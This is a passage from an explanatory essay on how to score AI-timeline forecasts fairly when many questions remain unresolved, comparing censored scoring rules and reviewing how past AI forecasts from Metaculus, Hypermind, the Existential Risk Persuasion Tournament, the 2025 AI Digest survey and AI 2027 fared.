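Here f(t) is the height of the forecaster's probability curve at time t. Cara beat Ana on this score once all 100 questions counted. Metaculus does something similar when an event falls outside a question's date range. It scores the forecast as a yes-or-no question, using the probability the forecaster left outside the range.

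The second score is the continuous ranked probability score with the integral stopped at the evaluation date:

CRPS up to c = ∫₀ᶜ (H(s) − F(s))² ds.

As before, H(s) is 0 until the event and 1 from then on. For an open question, H is always 0, so the score is ∫₀ᶜ F(s)² ds. The score adds up the Brier penalties for every deadline that has passed and leaves out all later deadlines, even for events that have already happened. Statisticians call it a threshold-weighted CRPS because deadlines up to the threshold c have a weight of 1 and later ones a weight of 0.

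Suppose one forecaster spreads her probability evenly over the five years from the start of 2026, and another spreads his over ten years. At the start of 2030 she has given the event an 80% chance of having happened, and he has given it 40%. Their penalties are:

| Forecast | Log score, event at start of 2028 | CRPS, event at start of 2028 | Log score, still open | CRPS, still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
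| Even over five years | 1.61 | 0.45 years | 1.61 | 0.85 years |
| Even over ten years | 2.30 | 1.01 years | 0.51 | 0.21 years |

The earlier forecast does better if the event has happened, and the later one does better if it hasn't.

Both scores are proper because the scorer cuts off the forecasts in the same way as the outcomes. All the probability a forecaster put after c goes into a single category, "not yet". Every question then has a known outcome, and each forecaster has given a probability to every possible outcome, so an ordinary proper scoring rule applies. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, derive versions of several scores from this principle. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that the censored log score is proper.

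Forecasters have an incentive to be honest only about the part of the curve up to c, because nothing after c affects their scores. Someone who thinks a milestone may never happen can therefore be scored like anyone else. So can someone who gave probabilities only up to 2030, provided the evaluation date is no later than that.

The log penalty can still be infinite, but the CRPS penalty cannot exceed the time between the question's opening and the evaluation date.

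### The simulated products, with survivors included

Taggart and colleagues tested the corrected scores on their 10,000 simulated products. Each product's life was the sum of three random periods, averaging three, two and one months. Five invented forecasters knew different amounts about these periods. Hannah, who had the best information and used it correctly, should come first under any sound score.

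| Forecaster | What they knew | CRPS, only failures in the first 4 months | CRPS up to 6 months, all products | CRPS up to 12 months, all products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | Only the overall distribution | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 |
| Muli | The first period | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Hannah | The first two periods | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Penny | As Hannah, but assumed the third averaged half a month | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
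| Omar | As Hannah, but assumed the third averaged three months | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |

Penny's early forecasts beat Hannah's on the roughly 21% of products that failed in the first four months. But Hannah does better when all the products are scored at six months, with about 45% of them still working. Her score is 0.232 to Penny's 0.275, and her censored log score is 0.546 to Penny's 0.711 (lower is better for both).

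These comparisons differ in evaluation date as well as method. However, the corrected scores are proper at any date, so with this many products Hannah should also have come first at four months.

Taggart and colleagues also used the corrected CRPS on real flood forecasts from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. Two systems predicted when rivers at eight locations would pass flood levels within the next seven days. On more than 81% of the 665 forecast occasions, the river did not reach even the minor flood level in that time. With these cases included, one system had an average penalty of 3.29 hours and the other 3.74. Excluding them would have removed most of the evidence about false alarms.

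### Why the survival-CRPS still fails

Avati and colleagues proposed a similar score, the survival-CRPS, in *Countdown Regression* (2018). It gives an open question the same penalty as before, ∫₀ᶜ F(s)² ds, but scores a resolved question with the full CRPS, including deadlines after the evaluation date. This seems reasonable, because once an event has happened, the answer for every later deadline is yes. Avati and colleagues believed the score was proper.

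Rindt and colleagues prove that it is not. For resolved questions, the survival-CRPS includes an extra penalty,

∫ᶜ^∞ (1 − F(s))² ds,

where the integral runs from c onwards. This penalises forecasters for any doubt that the event would have happened by each later date. If the question is still open, they get no corresponding credit for that doubt. Deadlines after c therefore count only when the answer is yes, which brings early-resolution bias back.

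A forecaster can avoid the extra penalty by claiming that the event is certain to happen by the evaluation date c or immediately afterwards. Moving all the probability assigned to later dates to just after c does not worsen the score on open questions, and it improves the score on resolved ones.

Rindt and colleagues simulated waiting times with a constant hazard and a mean of 100, with any remaining events happening at 200. They typically stopped watching after about 10 units of time, so most events were still to come. They compared the true distribution with a false forecast that had a mean of 25, using two scores on which lower is better. The false forecast had the better survival-CRPS, at 1.646 against 3.884 for the true distribution. The censored log score ranked them correctly, with 0.513 for the true distribution and 0.626 for the false forecast.

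The survival-CRPS also fails in the product simulation. After two months, when fewer than 2% of the products had failed, Penny scored 0.005 and Hannah 0.007. On the 100 questions, Cara and Ana would tie at 3.00 years, while someone who forecast half the true mean wait would score 2.10.

Another mistake is to use each forecaster's own curve to fill in missing information about open questions. Jonkers and colleagues tested such scores in four simulated settings, each with five forecasts, one of which was the truth. A log score adjusted this way ranked the truth second in three settings, and a score related to the CRPS ranked it last in one. When the adjustment did not depend on the forecast being scored, the truth always ranked first.

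### Scoring medians, ranges and mean dates

Many AI forecasters publish only a median, perhaps with a range. A scorer can still use these, because a median is a quantile, a date by which the forecaster gives the event a stated probability α. The penalty for a quantile forecast x when the event happens at t is the quantile loss:

- α(t − x) if the event comes after the forecast date
- (1 − α)(x − t) if it comes on or before the forecast date.

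For a median, α is 0.5 and the penalty is half the gap. For a date by which the forecaster gives the event a 90% chance of happening, each year the event comes after that date adds 0.9 to the penalty, and each year it comes before adds 0.1.

To correct for open questions, the scorer replaces every date after c with c. She does this for forecasts and events alike, then calculates the penalty as usual. Suppose the scorer evaluates several medians at the start of 2027, with all dates falling at the start of the year:

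| Median | Penalty if the event came in 2025 | Penalty if it has not come by 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 2026 | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 2028 | 1 year | 0 |
| 2040 | 1 year | 0 |
| 2060 | 1 year | 0 |

The medians of 2028, 2040 and 2060 all get the same penalty, whether or not the event has happened. When the event came in 2025, they were off by 3, 15 and 35 years. Scoring those full gaps would penalize forecasters with later medians more when an event came early and give them no advantage when it didn't, which is the same mistake as in the survival-CRPS. The equal penalty may still seem unfair to the person who said 2028.

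The corrected score therefore cannot rank late forecasters by their medians. A scorer could rank them by F(2027) instead, since the person who said 2028 probably gave the event a higher chance of happening by 2027 than the person who said 2060. Dates for lower probabilities also help, because a scorer could already distinguish two people with medians of 2040 and 2060 if their 10% dates were 2026 and 2035.

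The product simulation shows how much information this cut-off can remove. Muli knew more than Lucy, but at six months their scores for their 90% dates were almost identical, because in about 97% of cases both had named a date more than six months away. Taggart and colleagues had to simulate 500,000 products, instead of 10,000, to show that Muli was better.

Ranges work the same way when their ends are quantiles. For a range that should contain the event half the time, the penalty is a quarter of the range's width, plus the distance from the range to the event if the event falls outside it. Suppose the range is 2026 to 2034 and the question is still open at the start of 2030. The scorer shortens the range to 2026–2030, and the penalty is one year.

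No score can correct the record for forecasts of mean dates, even if it includes unresolved questions. Suppose that in each of two worlds, a milestone has a 90% chance of arriving after exactly two years. Otherwise, it arrives after 12 years in the first world and 52 in the second, so the mean wait is 3 years in the first and 7 in the second. After ten years, the record in both worlds shows 90% of such questions resolved at year two and 10% still open. Any score based on that record must favour the same answer in both worlds, although the honest answers are 3 and 7. The median wait doesn't cause this problem because it is two years in both worlds.

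Absolute error is meant for scoring medians, so it can misrank forecasters who report means, even when every question has resolved. After every product had failed, Penny's mean dates had a smaller average absolute error than Hannah's, 0.706 months against 0.729, although Hannah was the better forecaster. Scoring the median of each forecaster's curve put Hannah ahead, with 0.686 against Penny's 0.754. Asking for a "most likely year" is worse. Taggart and colleagues note that no score reliably encourages people to report it honestly, even when every event has happened.

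A scorer can treat a bare date such as "AGI 2027" as a median, but should say that this is an assumption.

### Questions opened in different years

The corrected scores so far assume that every question has been open equally long, but most AI records contain questions added over many years. If the scorer knows when each question opened, she can measure c for each. A question that opened eight years ago gets c = 8, and one that opened last year gets c = 1.

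Older questions then influence the CRPS more, because their penalties can reach eight years, while penalties on the newest questions cannot exceed one. Dividing each penalty by its question's value of c makes the questions' influence more equal. The score remains proper because c does not depend on when the event happened.

Suppose a platform opened 100 questions at the start of each of 2018, 2022 and 2025, and someone scores them at the start of 2026. Each event has a 30% chance of happening within three years, made up of 11% in the first year and 19% in the next two. One way to check three-year forecasts is to use only the 2018 and 2022 questions. Of these 200 events, 60 happened within three years, or 30%.

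Kvamme and Borgan (2019) recommend this method in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*. For each length of time, they use only cases that have been under observation for at least that long. This amounts to applying the date filter separately to one-year forecasts, two-year forecasts and so on. The scorer must leave out the 2025 questions even if they have resolved.

Sometimes the scorer has the waiting time for each resolved question but does not know how long the question could have stayed under observation. She can then weight each case by the inverse of its chance of being observed. Let K(t) be the chance that a question has been under observation for at least t years. For a forecast F(h) of what would happen within h years, the weighted Brier penalty is:

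- (1 − F(h))² / K(t) if the event happened at time t, within h years
- F(h)² / K(h) if the question was still open after h years
- 0 if observation ended before h years without the event.

In the example, every question has been under observation for a year, so K is 1 for the first year. Only two-thirds have been under observation for three years, so events in the second and third years have a weight of 1.5. Each counts for itself and half of a similar event that nobody has had time to observe. The weighted count is 33 × 1 + 38 × 1.5 = 90 events. The 140 questions that stayed open for three years count as 210, so the rate is 90 out of 300, which is again 30%.

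*When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) traces most scores of this kind to work by Graf and colleagues in 1999. These scores rely on observation time being unrelated to how soon the event happens. If question writers in 2025 chose nearer milestones than question writers did in 2018, the older questions would be poor substitutes for the newer ones. The weighted count would include too few events, and forecasters would seem to have expected events too soon.

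Estimating separate weights for different types of question can make matters worse. Kvamme and Borgan show that if the information used reveals when each case will leave observation, the estimated weights can remove the open cases from the score. The forecast that scores best then gives a case zero chance of remaining open as soon as its observation ends. In their simulation, a model that learned to do this scored better than the true distribution.

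They found a similar problem in data on when customers cancelled a music-streaming subscription. Leaving the unresolved cases out of training made a model exaggerate cancellations, but the model still did better over long periods under the usual weighted Brier score. It did worse when they compared only customers who had been observed for long enough.

The censored log score needs no such weights, because the penalty for a resolved question is −ln f(t) however long it might have stayed under observation, and the scorer already knows how long an open question has been open. The CRPS does need an adjustment, so Jonkers and colleagues take the part of the penalty from each time s after an event at time t and multiply it by K(s)/K(t), the chance that the scorer would still have been watching at s.

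All these methods can fail if observation stops for a reason related to the event. Jonkers and colleagues discuss forecasts of kidney injury in intensive care, where observation ends when a patient leaves or dies. Either may be related to the patient's risk of kidney injury. A scorer of AI forecasts faces the same problem if a platform annuls questions when progress on a benchmark slows.

### Weighting resolved questions alone

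If a record includes only resolved questions, weighting each one by the inverse of its chance of being included can correct part of the bias. This gives more weight to questions that took a long time to resolve, which are underrepresented in such a record, as long incubation periods were in the early AIDS data.

In the example with three sets of questions, about 110 events have happened by 2026. About 64% of them took three years or less, compared with a true chance of 30%. Weighting each event by the inverse of its chance of being observed lowers the figure to 49%, which is still much too high.

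The remaining error comes from events that take more than eight years. None of the questions has been open that long, so no weighting can add these events to the record. The 49% is the share that came within three years among events that came within eight. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, explain that such data show the distribution of waiting times up to the longest period of observation, but not the proportion of events that take longer. The resolved questions would look the same whether 60% of milestones arrived within eight years or only 6%, provided the pattern within those years was the same.

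A scorer who weights only the resolved questions will therefore still favour a forecaster who says every event will happen within eight years. The scorer could assume a shape for the rest of the curve and estimate the missing share, but could not use the observed events to check that assumption. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* recommends testing how much the results change if some event times had no chance of being observed.

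### How rankings change with the evaluation date

The corrected scores can still rank forecasters differently at different dates. In the product simulation, Omar leads Muli at six months, with a CRPS of 0.380 to Muli's 0.440 (lower is better). By 12 months Muli leads, with 0.920 to Omar's 0.943.

Omar knew more about each product than Muli did, but he overestimated how long its final period would last. Muli used his information correctly. Omar's extra knowledge made him more accurate for deadlines up to about six and a half months, while Muli was more accurate for deadlines beyond seven months. The score at 12 months includes both ranges of deadlines, and Muli's advantage on the later ones outweighs Omar's on the earlier ones.

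Both results are valid because the scores measure different things. A proper score should rank Hannah first at both dates, but the order of the others may change. Their order also depends on which score is used. Under the censored log score, Omar is ahead of Muli at both six and 12 months.

An AI forecaster who understands current systems well but underestimates later progress could similarly lead in 2027 and fall behind by 2035. Someone who chooses the evaluation date after seeing the scores could therefore choose the winner. It is better to fix the date in advance and plot the average Brier penalty for each deadline up to that date. The area under the curve is the CRPS, and readers can see where one forecaster overtakes another.

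### Choosing a method

| Data available | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Full probability curves and opening dates for all questions | Censored log score and CRPS up to the evaluation date | Neither tests the curve after that date |
| Full curves, but unknown observation periods for resolved questions | Censored log score, or weighted Brier score or CRPS | Observation must not end for reasons connected with the event |
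| A probability of the event within a set number of years | Brier score on all questions that opened at least that long ago | Recent questions do not count, even if they have resolved |
| Medians, other quantiles or ranges | Quantile loss, with all later dates moved to the evaluation date | Late forecasters often tie |
| Mean dates | None until every event has happened, so ask for medians | Rare but very late events can change the mean greatly |
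| Resolved questions only, with opening dates | Inverse weighting, to study timing within the longest observation period | It cannot fairly rank early forecasters against late ones |

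## What AI forecasts show once their dates have passed

Some AI forecasts need no correction for early-resolution bias because they concern fixed dates that have already passed. Several groups have made such forecasts since 2019, including generalists with no special knowledge of AI. *AI 2027* also contains some.

### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned an AI forecasting tournament from Metaculus, with cash prizes. Its 111 questions covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead. Forecasters predicted numbers such as benchmark scores, supercomputer speeds, the market value of technology companies, and how many papers would appear in a given field of machine learning. By June 2023, when Prieto last updated his analysis, 69 of the questions had clear answers. Many of the other 42 were probably not due yet.

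Prieto looked up where each answer fell in the crowd's probability distribution. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, a tenth of the answers should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on. Across all 69 questions, the answers were consistent with this pattern. But the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and the number of papers. Its economic forecasts were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

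When the crowd expected too much progress, it was often badly wrong. The answer fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th, a range that should contain four times as many answers. However, some of these overestimates have little to do with AI. The supercomputers in these forecasts mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months may depend on conference deadlines.

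Some forecasts of individual benchmarks were far too low. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind for four benchmarks, to be checked every June from 2022 to 2025. For MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, Hypermind's forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. Almost all of the rise came from one system, Minerva, which raised the record from 7% to 50%.

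In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared several groups' forecasts with the June 2023 results on two of the four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. His own forecasts from July 2022 did well, with the results at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, and the Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result was far above the range they had thought plausible. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%.

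### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by 2025. The next large group of questions is due to resolve in 2030.

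Both groups underestimated how well AI would do by a fixed date on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests whether a model can answer questions about long texts. The table gives the probability each group assigned to each result.

| Benchmark | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 30.0% | 12.2% |

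The institute reports lower averages, 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, because it includes a fourth question, which asked in what year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. If no AI had succeeded, the averages would be those in the table, so this is a mild case of early-resolution bias. The Olympiad forecasts were still poor, but a fair score would also include the tournament's other date questions, such as when the first advanced AI will arrive.

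The three fixed-date results are stronger evidence against the superforecasters than against the experts. If the percentages are the chances of scores at least as high as the actual ones, and the three tests are independent, well-calibrated forecasters would have about a 28% chance of being as surprised by the three results together as the experts were. They would have about a 4% chance of being as surprised as the superforecasters were.

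The experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, according to Steinhardt. The best score by the end of that year was 94.8% on Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, which suggests the experts were up to 15 points too low. That score was almost exactly at their 95th percentile, so they presumably gave a score that high about a 5% chance, well below 21.4%. The tournament may have used a lower score under its own rules, which would make their error smaller.

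The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were much lower, with a 95th percentile of 55%. Minerva had already scored 50%, and Steinhardt concludes that the superforecasters had missed this result. They raised their forecasts in the final round. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from who had heard about Minerva.

The superforecasters also expected less spending on AI than the experts did. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports median forecasts of $35 million from the superforecasters and $60 million from the experts for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024. The research group Epoch AI had already put current spending at $60 million in its own model.

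In the tournament, the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

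*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's full report on all 38 questions, finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. On MATH, however, assuming no change from Minerva's score would have been wrong by more than 40 points.

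### The survey of forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked its followers to forecast AI progress over the year. Epoch AI reviewed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents were not typical of the public, or even of AI experts. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

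Epoch AI reports on all 11 of the survey's questions, seven of which asked for a number. The table's last column divides the actual rise by the rise the median forecaster expected, so anything above 100% means the forecast was too low.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual rise as a share of forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research, where 1 matches a human expert | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
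| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

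The forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-Bench. On Cybench, some thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because an AI that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

Luck played some part in the FrontierMath result. While forecasters were still answering, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. The 24% score came from OpenAI's own tests, but Epoch AI's tests, which had measured o3 at no more than 18.7%, determined the outcome.

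The other benchmark figures are not very precise either. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its scores at the start and end of the year are hard to compare. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the test's seven tasks and leaves out two leading models that might have scored higher.

Revenue was the largest underestimate. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even with the correct starting figure, a forecast that revenue would triple would have given only $19.2 billion.

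The remaining four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. It removed the fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score the 40% forecast for it. If the forecasts were accurate and the three outcomes were independent, all three ratings would rise about 12% of the time, so the three increases are weak evidence that the forecasts were too low.

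Some people also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. An average of 81% of the ranges contained the outcome on the five benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. These forecasters seem to have judged their uncertainty about benchmarks well, though this is based on only five outcomes.

Among the individual forecasters, Ajeya Cotra came third. She reviewed her answers in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue. She notes that this contradicts the usual view that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice.

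### Why ten misses may count as one

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmarks partly measure the same ability. Forecasts for several benchmarks can therefore all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose ten milestones depend on a new training method. If the method works, each milestone has a 90% chance of arriving by the deadline. If it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. In either case, the milestones arrive independently of each other. Ana thinks the method has an 80% chance of working, and Ben thinks it has a 20% chance. Ana therefore gives each milestone a 74% chance of arriving (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and Ben gives each 26%.

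All ten arrive. A scorer who treats them as independent calculates (0.74/0.26)¹⁰ and concludes that the evidence favours Ana by about 35,000 to 1. But Ana and Ben both expected the milestones to arrive together if the method worked. The probabilities they gave to all ten arriving were:

- Ana: 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ = 28%
- Ben: 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 7%

The evidence therefore favours Ana by only 4 to 1. A single milestone would have favoured her by 2.8 to 1, so the other nine add little. Together, the ten milestones show that the method worked, which Ana had thought four times as likely as Ben did, but they show almost nothing else about which of the two is the better forecaster.

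The same problem arises in judging whether one forecaster is biased. Suppose Cara gives the method a 50% chance of working, and therefore gives each milestone a 50% chance of arriving. If the milestones were independent, the chance of all ten arriving would be only 1 in 1,024, and she would seem far too cautious if they did. Because the milestones share a cause, the chance is 17%, so all ten could easily arrive even if her probabilities were exactly right.

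Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent outcomes. If every pair of n outcomes has the same correlation ρ, their average varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. In Cara's case ρ is 0.64, so the ten milestones are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Even a hundred milestones would be worth less than 1.6.

This weakens the evidence against the tournament's superforecasters but doesn't eliminate it. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, and the same few advances probably raised scores on all three. If the scores were perfectly correlated, the three misses would amount to one surprise with a probability between 7% and 20%, instead of the 4% calculated above.

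In the end-2025 survey, forecasts were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, even though scores on the five benchmarks are correlated. Forecasters may have foreseen the general rise in ability but misjudged its effect on particular tests. If so, the five benchmarks count as more than one independent outcome, but one year of results is too little to estimate how many.

Adding forecasters doesn't solve this problem. The survey had 317 answers about revenue but only one revenue outcome, so an unexpected boom in sales would have made most respondents wrong at once.

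### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. It included 15 numerical predictions that were checkable after the end of 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on these measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%. A month later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70% to 90%.

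These percentages are pace multipliers. A simple way to calculate one is to divide the time needed to reach some level in the scenario by the time needed in reality. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario predicted a valuation of $500 billion by June 2025, about two months later, but OpenAI took about six months to reach it, so the multiplier for valuation is roughly a third. For revenue it is slightly above 1, because OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year when the scenario had predicted $18 billion.

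Comparing amounts instead of times can give a different multiplier. Suppose a scenario has revenue growing at a constant percentage rate from $5 billion to $20 billion in a year, and actual revenue is $10 billion at the end of that year. The scenario reached $10 billion after six months, so the multiplier based on time is 0.5. The multiplier based on amounts is 0.33, because revenue rose by $5 billion of the predicted $15 billion.

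Lifland and Kokotajlo also use the multiplier to adjust the scenario's later dates. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those times by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves this period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. This assumes the pace stays the same. Their own model, which allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, gives mid-2028 to mid-2030.

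Forecasters who grade their own predictions make choices that affect the grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains that averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%. The authors instead averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than measures of what AI can do. That choice was reasonable and lowered their grade, but they made it after seeing the results, and readers could fairly prefer the higher figures.

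The grade also depends on what the scenario predicted, which was not always clear. One prediction was about the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, and the graph originally published for it contained an error. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as the authors' model implied, but 0.66 times as fast as the original graph showed.

Another measure was how much AI speeds up research on AI software, for which the AI Futures Project had to estimate both the starting point and the result. In a comment, the project explained that its original estimate for early 2025 was too high because it predated an experiment by the evaluator METR, which found that AI was slowing programmers down. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as that original estimate, which would imply almost no progress over the year, although the project does not believe that. The evidence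 still varied widely in 2026. A METR study found speedups of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought were too low, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of about four times.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judge that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace. This is weaker evidence than the quantitative results, because "on pace" is easier to claim for a description, and some of the descriptions were already true when they published them. They also note some misses, such as expecting the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals when its lead was no more than about two months.

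Even a fair grade would be hard to interpret, because *AI 2027* is a modal scenario, meaning it follows the course its authors considered most likely. Forecasts of when a technology will arrive usually have a long tail of late dates, since the technology can be delayed by decades but can't arrive before today. The median is then later than the most likely date, so even if a forecaster's probabilities are right, events will be slower than the scenario more often than not.

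In the scenario, an AI that can do any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply, arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts, lists the authors' own median from April 2025 as roughly 2028, and the middle of that year is 38 months after publication. If that AI arrives on their median date, the average multiplier up to then will be about 23/38, or 0.6. Their 65% grade is therefore close to what their probabilities implied, and a grade of 70% to 90% would mean progress has been somewhat faster than they expected. This comparison is rough because different measures need not all slow down by the same proportion.

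### Who was too slow, and on what

The forecasts that were clearly too slow are mostly from 2021 and 2022 and mostly about benchmarks. On MATH, Hypermind's forecasters were 38 points too low after only ten months. The tournament's experts were up to 15 points too low two years ahead, and the superforecasters gave the outcome less than half the probability that the experts did. By 2025, a group that followed AI closely showed no consistent bias on benchmarks. Forecasters may have learned from their mistakes, or the survey may have attracted people who had expected fast progress all along.

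The same group expected about half the actual revenue. Not everyone who expected rapid progress was that far off, since *AI 2027*'s revenue figure for OpenAI was only about 10% too low. Forecasts ran ahead of the actual results on SWE-Bench, public concern about technology, and the number of papers in the older Metaculus tournament. If treated as a prediction, the *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast on most of its measures.

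Prominent public predictions for 2025 were much worse. *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates 12 of them, and nine overestimated what AI would achieve. One person predicted that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025, but the best score was about 37%. Another gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. However, the author chose the predictions for convenience, and warns that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI.

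None of these results shows that people who expect AGI soon are better at forecasting AI. In the end-2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. They scored lower on average (−0.014 against 0.059, where higher is better), but the difference could easily be chance. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks.

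One reason may be that people who expect similar benchmark scores can still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree less about how quickly scores will rise than about how much a high score shows about an AI's ability to do real work.

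## Claims of vindication made before the forecast dates

AI forecasters are often judged before their forecasts are due. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra concluded that her forecast for that December was already too low. In October, Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. Both may be right, but some kinds of error can't be detected early. The best score so far can only rise, so a forecast of it can be proved too low before its due date but not too high. Dana's forecasts of this kind were correct medians, yet in June the only errors visible were underestimates.

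### Todd's case

Todd presents impressive evidence from his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined the LEAP panel and forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026. That was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, yet AI scored 53% a year before that date.

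Revenue also exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, whose scenario was too fast on most measures, gave its largest company annualised revenue of only $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Todd finds that company leaders came closest and were only slightly too optimistic. He attributes his own errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. Many other forecasters faced the same uncertainty, so much of their error may come from a single mistake repeated across many questions.

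### Which forecasts were due

The table sorts Todd's main examples by whether their dates had passed when he published on 24 October 2026.

| Forecast | Date it was for | What had happened | Could it already have proved too high? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps with 4% of work tasks (most forecasters) | End of 2025 | 5.7% | Yes |
| Largest AI company earns $38bn a year (*AI 2027*) | September 2026 | About $65bn | Yes |
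| FrontierMath at 32% (Todd) | End of 2026 | 94% by September | No |
| LiveCodeBench Pro at 23% (Todd) | End of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | No |
| AI does three-hour tasks with 80% reliability (most forecasters) | End of 2026 | Reached in April | No |
| OpenAI and Anthropic at $90bn a year (superforecasters) | End of 2026 | $100bn by July | Not conclusively |
| Frontier AI revenue of $225bn a year (Todd) | End of 2026 | Undecided | Not conclusively |
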